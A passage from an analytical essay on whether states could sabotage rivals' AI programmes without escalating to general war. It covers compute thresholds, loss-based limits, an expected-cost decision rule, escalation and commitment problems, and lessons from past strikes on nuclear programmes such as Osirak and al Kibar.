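Low distinguishability makes it hard for an attacker to identify the right target, and high integration makes it hard to hit that target without damaging other systems. If a computing cluster used for AI research also runs a country's business software and some of its military intelligence, an attack on the research stops those as well. Even if the attacker meant to halt only one project, the rival's generals will notice that they have lost some of their own systems.

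People who want to slow AI by agreement have run into the same difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate computing that improves AI from computing that does not. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather count a harmless activity as dangerous than miss a dangerous one. This is sensible for a company that would lose only some computing time. An attacker that followed the same rule would destroy much harmless computing, and its list of targets would grow towards the hundreds that Mazarr expects.

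Inspections could help to tell the uses apart, but Daley warns that a monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. He raises this as an obstacle to arms control, and it is a larger one when the monitor has threatened sabotage, because the same facts would help it to choose targets. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards transparency. It might, if each side thinks the other can already find its data centres, but the threat also gives each side a stronger reason to keep inspectors out.

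Governments must judge for themselves how much certainty is enough, because no instrument can measure it. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than seismological findings. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Officials who wanted to attack an AI programme, or to avoid attacking one, could argue over ambiguous evidence in much the same way.

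### Whether a number could mark the threshold

The dispute would be easier to settle if a single measurement showed how close a model was to being dangerous. OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal was meant to help AI companies restrain themselves, and it did not discuss attacks.

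Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability p, its loss is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct fragment.

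On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

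Measuring a model's loss could give some warning of its strength before it is finished. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. His paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

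| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The measure also tracks capability poorly over longer periods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

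Kaplan also warns that developers can shift a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable between companies.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a developer would still make if it could not improve its pretraining. He examined 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. On those figures, a developer stuck at one level of perplexity would still make about half the usual progress, with an error range of 35% to 75%. It might make more, because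 it would put more effort into other improvements. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

These objections apply to a voluntary limit among companies that publish their scores. To learn a model's score, a foreign government would also need either the model itself or the developer's private records, which the developer would have good reason to falsify. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how poorly the score can track capability. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as its makers liked.

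A rival government whose spies obtained one developer's records over several years could still tell from the trend in loss when something important had changed. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as the earlier rate of about 0.022.

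It would also know that it had less time. Suppose a government believes that models become dangerous at some level of loss and decides to act when loss is still 0.02 above that level. It would have had almost 11 months to act at the old rate, but would have less than seven weeks at the new one. It would also have to know the dangerous level in advance, which nobody does. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

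Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has begun publishing an estimate of how much of its own research AI performs, and plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company to check such figures. This estimate comes closer than the other proposed measures to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja want, but it depends on access that no company would willingly give to a hostile state. Even for evaluators on good terms with the developers, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The models they tested were already open to the public.

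A state has some chance of estimating from outside how much computation a rival uses in a training run. Daley thinks monitoring this is defensible for now, because a large run needs chips and power and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He calls it a warning indicator and does not claim that it measures capability. Training computation is an imperfect guide to capability because some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when people use them, and because better algorithms let a run of the same size produce a more capable model each year.

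A state could repeatedly lower the limit to keep pace, but each reduction would put additional ordinary projects over it. A state that acted only on what it could check from outside would threaten large training runs in general, including many that would never have produced anything dangerous.

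## How an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could become a general war

A state that threatened large training runs in general would be targeting many sites inside a nuclear-armed country, on evidence it could not fully check. Critics doubt that such an attack would stay limited. If it escalated, the attacker would be fighting the war it had hoped to avoid by trying to stop its rival's AI instead of defeating the rival.

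### How much risk of war an attack can justify

A government can compare what an attack would gain with what it might set off. The attack is worthwhile only if

q·s·L > c + w·W

On the left, q is the chance that the rival would gain dominance and use it without the attack, s is the share of that risk that the attack removes, and L is the loss from being dominated (not a level of capability here). On the right, c is the direct loss from the attack, w is the chance that it leads to general war, and W is the loss from that war.

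Suppose q is 0.3, s is 0.4, c is 2, and L and W are both 100. The attack removes 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 units of expected loss. Subtracting c leaves 10, so the attack is worthwhile only if w, the chance of general war, is below 10%. Nobody knows the real values, but the rule shows which matter most. Setting c to zero would raise the limit only to 12%. Even an attack that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile only if w were below 28%.

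If a state deliberately starts a general war to defeat its rival, w is 100%. In this example, that would always do more harm than good, because the war's harm is 100 and the danger it removes is at most 30. Denial looks better than defeat almost entirely because its advocates assume a much lower w, and their claim that denial is the narrower task depends largely on the same assumption. The number of buildings to destroy and the price of the weapons matter far less, except where they affect the risk of war.

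Timing also affects the limit, because a state that waits for better evidence has less left to prevent. The table uses invented values for attacks made early, midway and late. Its last column assumes that general war would be five times as bad as being dominated, as a government might think if it expected the war to go nuclear.

| When the state attacks | q | s | Highest acceptable w if W = 100 | If W = 500 |
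|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, on weak evidence | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5% | 1% |
| Midway | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14% | 2.8% |
| Late, on strong evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% | 1.4% |

People who fear that a rival will lose control of a superintelligence may set L well above W, because that could kill everyone. If L were 300 in the original example, the limit would rise from 10% to 34%. Delaney observes that people can reasonably disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely anyone is to keep superintelligence under control, and therefore about whether sabotage is better than an unopposed race.

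He also gives a reason to set q lower than alarmed officials might. A state could be strong enough to overpower any rival and still lose more than it gained by doing so, for instance because a few nuclear weapons might survive or because trade was more profitable. If a rival has a 60% chance of gaining dominance and a 50% chance of using it once gained, q is 0.3.

### How wars stay limited without an agreement

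States at war rarely negotiate how they will fight. Schelling thought they arrive at limits by tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct what it will refrain from as long as the other does the same. Because they cannot discuss details, they tend to settle on limits that are obvious to both, such as a river, a border or a ban on a whole class of weapon. In the Korean War, American aircraft mostly left bases in China alone, China left American bases in Japan alone, and nobody used nuclear weapons. Using no nuclear weapons was a much easier limit to keep than using only a few would have been, since neither side could have known how many the other would tolerate.

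The United States and its nuclear-armed rivals have also never openly bombed each other's home territory. A missile strike on a data centre would break that limit. The attacker could propose a new limit, striking only data centres, but the victim might not recognise it. The same buildings may serve businesses and military intelligence, and damage to their power supply would spread further. The next limit everyone would recognise is the one against using nuclear weapons.

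Fighting between nuclear powers can stop before it becomes a general war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone attacks, including on air bases, and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. But neither was trying to stop the other from acquiring something that might settle their whole rivalry, as a state attacking a rival's AI data centres would be.

Any estimate of w has to specify the kind of attack, because a cyberattack is less likely than bombing to lead to war. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, and Delaney contrasts this with missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects, which are far outside accepted conduct. A reasonable figure for a cyberattack that spoils a training run may be far too low for bombing the data centre.

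### The size of the campaign

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. Mazarr summarises their argument as being that the threat is not credible, because neither side could hit the hundreds of targets without using nuclear weapons. A conventional campaign would have to be very large. If four weapons had to reach each site and defences stopped half of those fired, attacking 300 sites would require 2,400 weapons. Even attacking 40 sites, close to the several dozen targets in the 2026 model of attacks on compute, would require 320.

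To deliver so many weapons, the attacker's aircraft and ships would have to come within range repeatedly. Air forces usually prepare for this by attacking the radars, anti-aircraft missiles, airfields and headquarters used to defend against their aircraft. Many of the first targets would therefore be manned military sites across much of the country. The attacker could still describe its aim as limited, but the victim would have lost part of its air defences before the main attack on its AI began. The victim would have to decide how to respond while it still had the forces to do so.

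This objection is much weaker against sabotage by hackers or insiders, who do not have to get past anti-aircraft missiles. It is also weaker against a surprise raid on a handful of sites, but such a raid only interrupts the largest training runs. An attacker needs the large campaign to suppress research that can run in many ordinary data centres, or to keep destroying new chips as they arrive.

### What the victim would be fighting for

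War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so political scientists ask why states don't instead agree to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. One of the answers Fearon gave in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing how a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

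In a simple model, two states are dividing something that yields 1 unit of value a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it for good. Each has an even chance of winning today, and the damage would cost each a tenth of the total. Fighting now is worth 4 units to each state, which is half of the 10 units minus 1 for the damage. An equal split would give each of them 5, so both prefer peace.

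Now suppose that from next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning a war. The other would then gain nothing by fighting (a 10% chance of winning, less a tenth for damage), so the rising state could leave it with nothing. Even if the rising state gave up everything in the first year, the declining state would get only 1 unit over the whole period, so it does better by attacking at once. The rising state would willingly promise an equal split, but it cannot prove that it will keep its word.

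Delaney considers whether the United States could make a believable promise of this kind to China. For example, it might instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that anything done in advance would bind a state that had become dominant, because pressure from other countries would no longer matter to it. Rendall and colleagues are a little more hopeful, and mention that advanced AI might give countries new ways to make binding commitments.

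If a state sabotages a rival's AI programme to prevent a shift in power without a wider war, but keeps its own programme running, power starts to shift towards the attacker. The victim now expects to fall behind and cannot trust the attacker not to exploit its lead, so it has the same reason to fight immediately that the attacker had. Anything that strengthens the attacker's case for striking therefore also strengthens the victim's case for striking back.

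The attacker could weaken this motive by halting its own programme too. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. He expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

A victim may also care less about gaining dominance than its rival does about being dominated. Delaney notes that dominance is not a priority for the American public, and that the United States could achieve most of its goals in a world it shared with China. He puts the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at about 60%. A president might still refuse, because backing down could look weak. If the United States refused 40% of the time, fewer than a quarter of those refusals would have to lead to general war for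 the overall chance of general war (w) to stay below 10%. That is believable for cyberattacks, but it looks optimistic for missile strikes on American soil.

A government that did refuse could escalate in many ways. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which a government can raise its bid by making nuclear war more likely or even by using a few nuclear weapons. He uses the comparison to reassure readers that AI will not let one country dictate to another, but it should worry a country planning to destroy another's AI.

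### Mistaking the attack for a disarming strike

Some governments might tolerate the loss of a few data centres if they knew that the attacker wanted nothing more. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that a conventional American campaign against China could look to Beijing like an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons, because strikes on submarines, missile bases and command networks would damage both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this overlap entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he described how a state might attack a satellite or radar to gain an advantage in a conventional war. If the victim also relied on it for warning of nuclear attack, it might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike.

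Neither was writing about AI, but a bombing campaign against data centres could create the same confusion. The attacker would blind radars so that its aircraft could get through, and some of the computers it destroyed might be processing military intelligence. Suppose the government under attack first sees a 5% chance that the attacker is going after its nuclear weapons, then loses part of its warning network. If that loss is ten times as likely in an attack on its nuclear weapons as in a raid on data centres, the government should now put the chance at about 34%. It may have only minutes to decide whether to launch its missiles before it loses them.

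The attacker's choice of weapon can add to the confusion. According to Delaney, China seems to have no long-range missile that Americans could be sure was conventional if it were fired at the United States. He thinks this could make China especially reluctant to use conventional missiles against American data centres.

Still, a careful government might be able to tell a raid on data centres from a disarming attack, because the missiles would not be heading for silos or submarine bases and the attacker could announce its purpose. A government confident that enough of its weapons would survive could also wait before responding. Mistaking a raid for a disarming attack is therefore least dangerous between states with secure second-strike forces, which are also the states that are too strong to defeat.

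Fear of AI could weaken that confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find and attack, and that nuclear powers would then have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. A race would also leave them less time to calm a crisis. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, but he thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned first strike.

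Mazarr and his colleagues see a similar danger in the AI contest itself. Because nobody can say when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily start a war by mistake. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when, in his view, peace held because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, because its attack is useful only before the rival's AI is finished.

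Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is meant to work by disrupting a dangerous project before completion, not by retaliation, and that it only has to last for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement. They also point out that nuclear deterrence has survived many departures from its textbook assumptions. This is a fair clarification, but it doesn't remove the pressure to act early, and a government in a hurry is more likely to misread what it sees.

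### Attacking more than once

The 10% limit in the original example applies to everything the state must do to reduce the danger, which may take several attacks. The table keeps the total benefit at 12 units and subtracts 2 units for the direct losses from each attack.

| Attacks needed | Total direct cost | Highest acceptable chance of general war | Highest acceptable chance per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
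| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 0.4% |

The direct losses from six attacks would by themselves cancel the whole benefit. The earlier delay estimates implied that a state might need one to five attacks to hold a rival back for five years. If it needed four or five, the benefit would outweigh the losses only if each attack carried almost no risk of general war.

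The risk of general war might fall with experience. If a state's hackers had ruined several training runs and the victim had replied only in kind, both governments would have a fair idea of what the other would tolerate, which is how tacit bargaining is supposed to work. But the victim would also be moving its chips into guarded and hardened sites, so the attacker would probably need more force each time. And if the attacker had called the first attack a single, limited act, a second would destroy any trust that assurance had earned. Schelling warned that a coercer must convince its target that no second demand will follow, and this applies especially to an attacker that already expects to need several strikes.

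### Retaliation against data centres and over Taiwan

A victim's most obvious reply is to attack the attacker's data centres, which might help end the fighting. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM points out that a state whose AI project has been sabotaged can usually still sabotage its rival's. If both sides lost similar shares of their computing power, neither would gain much on the other, and the commitment problem would ease. Governments would also find it fairly easy to recognise such an exchange as limited.

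The United States and China are badly matched for an exchange of strikes on data centres, though. China has far fewer chips to lose and, according to the paper presenting the 2026 model, could hardly reach enough American sites to matter. If China could not respond in kind, it would have to do nothing, rely on hackers, or hit something else, such as American ships, satellites or bases in Asia. Attacks on those would kill service members and weaken the American military, giving Washington new reasons to escalate that had nothing to do with AI.

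Taiwan is a particular worry because China claims the island and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Of China's options, an attack on the island's chip plants would cause the longest delay, much longer than one on data centres alone, but it would also be among the most likely to start a general war.

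A war could also lead to an attack on data centres. Delaney thinks that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish. It would also add less to the risk of general war, because much of that risk would already exist. A state that had rejected such an attack in peacetime might then decide it was worthwhile, and a limited war over Taiwan would spread to both homelands.

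### Whether the victim can deter sabotage

A country can use the risk of general war to try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that the United States could go further by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects, and hiding their progress so that a rival could not judge when or where to strike. They consider this risky, though not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed red lines.

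In the decision rule, the target is trying to raise the attacker's estimate of w, the chance of general war. With the original numbers, an attacker that put this chance at 11% should not strike even an undefended data centre that it could easily destroy.

A nuclear power can deter an attack on its data centres by convincing the attacker that the conflict might escalate to nuclear war, which is not difficult during a crisis between nuclear powers. An outright threat to start a nuclear war over some buildings is hard to believe, because carrying it out would not bring the chips back. The same commenter who defended MAIM concedes that threats of all-out retaliation are a plausible, though destabilising, way for a state to protect its AI.

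Such threats work less well against a desperate attacker. If a government is 90% sure that its rival will dominate it, and an attack would remove 80% of that danger, the limit on w rises to 70%. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. If the attack came, a target that had threatened massive retaliation would have to carry out the threat or publicly abandon it.

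### How likely states are to attack at all

RAND researchers have also studied how often leaders would attack in the first place. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also from RAND, has the same main finding.

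The newsletter Import AI lists four variables behind this judgement: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The expected power shift corresponds roughly to q and L, the attack's effectiveness to s, and the attacker's losses to the right-hand side of the decision rule. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets there first will keep a lasting lead.

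These are much the same beliefs that make sabotage seem justified. Import AI points out a resulting dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent someone else's. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly has seen what the technology can do and may already have weapons that make an attack less risky, while a state that is behind has to rely on a forecast of what the technology will do. This suggests that the leader might be more likely to use force against a lagging state that is about to catch up than the lagging state is to use force against the leader, although most discussion of MAIM concerns a lagging state sabotaging the leader.

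Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a preventive war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. There is some precedent for restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but neither did.

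Even if leaders are unlikely to attack data centres, an attack could still carry a high risk of general war. They may hold back because they think this risk is high. If advisers persuaded them that an attack would be narrow and manageable, they might attack more often, with no less risk of general war each time.

Rivals may instead find reasons to cooperate. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the race as a series of games and works out what each side is most likely to do. The last game adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the spread of AI to more actors. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for rivals to cooperate to limit that spread.

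### What a ladder of smaller steps would change

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the fear that attacks would escalate. They describe a ladder of responses, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They want states to make this ladder clear to one another in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a warning for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further, which would give the rival a chance to stop.

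Trying milder measures before a physical attack lowers the chance of general war by an amount that depends on how often the rival gives way to them. For example, a physical attack might carry a 30% chance of general war, and the attacker might first try covert sabotage and then an open cyberattack. If the rival gives way half the time at each step, the attacker reaches the physical attack only a quarter of the time, and the overall chance of general war falls to 7.5%, ignoring any risk from the earlier steps. If the rival gives way only 10% of the time at each step, the chance is still about 24%.

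The RAND critics, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to halt. This supports the lower figure for giving way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a stubborn rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might turn to less alarming research methods. They add that if it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, it would confirm its "belligerent intentions" to others. That inference is unsafe, because a state with peaceful plans would also protect its data centres after an attack.

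The ladder is a good answer to the problem of scale if the lower steps are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But secret sabotage causes only short delays before engineers notice it, and open cyberattacks give the victim a strong incentive to repair its defences. If those steps fail, the attacker faces the same large campaign as before, against a rival that has had time to prepare. A ladder also almost inevitably involves repeated attacks, so it helps with the problem of repetition only if the first few persuade the rival to stop.

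To reduce the harm from physical attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, much as states have put missile silos far from large cities. This would save lives, and a country that lost fewer people would be under less pressure to take revenge. But it might do little to stop that country from mistaking the attack for a strike on its nuclear forces, and could even make the mistake more likely. American silos stand in thinly populated states such as Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and China has built new silo fields in its northern and western deserts. A missile aimed at a data centre in one of those regions would look very much like one aimed at a silo.

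Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the victim of such an attack would be the original aggressor if it was trying to dominate everyone else through superintelligence, so the sabotage would be self-defence. Most people do not see a training run as aggression now, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney stress that norms would have to change a great deal, since governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as completely unacceptable.

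A change in norms could matter a great deal if it came before an attack. A country that had publicly agreed that fully automated AI research was an act of aggression would find it harder to justify a war over the loss of such a project, and its allies would be less likely to join in. But the victim would have to accept that its own project was aggressive, and a government that sincerely believed its AI was defensive would not. A new norm also wouldn't solve the commitment problem, since the victim would still fall behind if the attacker kept its own programme. It wouldn't help with Taiwan either, where the two governments already disagree about who would be the aggressor.

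Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest defence, which they also make about poor visibility, is that the danger comes from the race itself and not from MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. If this is right, w should count only the risk that an attack adds. Suppose the race alone carries a 6% chance of general war and an attack would raise it to 15%. Then w is 9%, and the attack in the original example is only just worthwhile.

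The argument depends on the existing risk of war being fairly high, but Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely. Mazarr reports that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect a sudden, decisive moment, and that most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition. He accepts that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change their minds. If it did, the risk of war without an attack would be higher, but each side would also value its own programme more, which would make the victim of an attack more likely to fight.

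## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942, and those attacks are the best evidence on whether a country can hold back a rival's most dangerous technology without defeating the rival. Nuclear programmes and AI developers both need scarce equipment in large buildings, and their scientists keep their knowledge if the buildings are destroyed. The biggest difference is pace, since a first nuclear weapon usually takes many years and AI companies replace their best models within months. A two-year delay therefore sets back an AI programme more, but the attacker has much less time to cause it.

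### When states attack, and how much delay they get

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that three conditions made either more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and widely divergent foreign policies. They found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

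In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the first condition, violent conflict, has a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. Another team later reproduced both numbers from the original data. A positive coefficient means a higher likelihood of attack. The 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain.

The finding about retaliation does not rule out that fear of retaliation could protect data centres. Every target in the data set lacked nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked conventional retaliation at worst. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test can also easily miss something that mattered in particular cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, writes that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the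 military consequences would be too severe.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear programmes work, using 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The favourable half of this result rests on very little evidence. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Each hit a programme concentrated at one site.

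The wartime campaign against German heavy water shows how much work it can take to cut off supply from even a single site. The plant, in occupied Norway, could not be moved and had no substitute, but the Allies still had to keep attacking for more than a year. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942. It lost a few months' production to a bombing raid in November 1943, according to Fuhrmann, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

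Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before any threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. They call this a paradox. AI strategists face the same choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late with little effect.

### Osirak and the target's reaction

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor outside Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed the reactor served a secret weapons programme. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel also argued that it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards might cause a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

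*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, finds mixed effects from a raid that many officials cited for years as proof that preventive attacks work. Before the raid, Iraq's efforts had been "both directionless and disorganized", according to the study, as quoted by USC Dornsife. The attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

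Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures from the political scientist Dan Reiter quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012).

Whether such a reaction cancels the delay depends on how much work was left. If a programme has W years of work left at its present pace, an attack adds D years of work, and the government then multiplies its effort by m, the programme finishes after (W + D)/m years. The attack delays it only if m is below 1 + D/W. The table assumes that the attack adds three years of work.

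| Years left before the attack | Increase in effort that cancels the delay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |

An early attack is therefore the easiest to undo, because the target has the most time to react. The staff of Iraq's nuclear programme grew more than 17-fold after the 1981 raid, though its progress did not speed up in proportion. The formula also holds only if the target would have finished. If Iraq would never have made a determined attempt at a bomb, the raid delayed nothing and only did harm. A defender of the raid can reply that nobody could be sure of that at the time, and that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

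The United States and China are less able to react this way. Neither could multiply its AI spending 25-fold, because its companies already spend so much. Either could still give one project most of its surviving chips, as the defender does in the 2026 model of attacks on compute.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief from the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state's reaction to an attack depends on how advanced its nuclear programme is. A state just starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state that has mastered the whole technology can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have more invested in continuing, so an attack may speed up the programme. She warned that Iran was already close to that stage. The two leading AI powers have certainly reached the equivalent stage in AI.

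The raid on Osirak also benefited Israel indirectly, Fuhrmann and Kreps note, because France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. An attack on an AI programme would probably do less to cut off the target's suppliers. The United States already restricts what China can buy, and Taiwan would be very unlikely to stop selling chips to American companies if China bombed them.

### A limited strike on Syria

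In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Syria did not retaliate, and it never rebuilt the reactor. This case fits the argument for denial best, because Israel stopped the project by destroying one building and did not attack Syria's government or army.

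Secrecy helped Israel and Syria avoid further fighting. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, faced little public pressure to retaliate. A government that had promised its neighbours not to build something would have the same reason to keep quiet about losing it. But a government could not disguise the destruction of a large AI data centre, because these sites are well known and their owners have customers and shareholders.

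Before bombing the Syrian reactor itself, Israel asked President George W. Bush to do it. According to the memoir that Fuhrmann quotes, Bush thought the bombing would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. He overestimated the reaction, at least to an Israeli raid, but Syria was weak and isolated and had been caught hiding a reactor.

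### Iraq after 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but a large part of the programme survived because the Americans did not know it was there. The US Air Force's survey of the war found that planners had begun with two nuclear sites on their target list; inspectors later identified more than 20.

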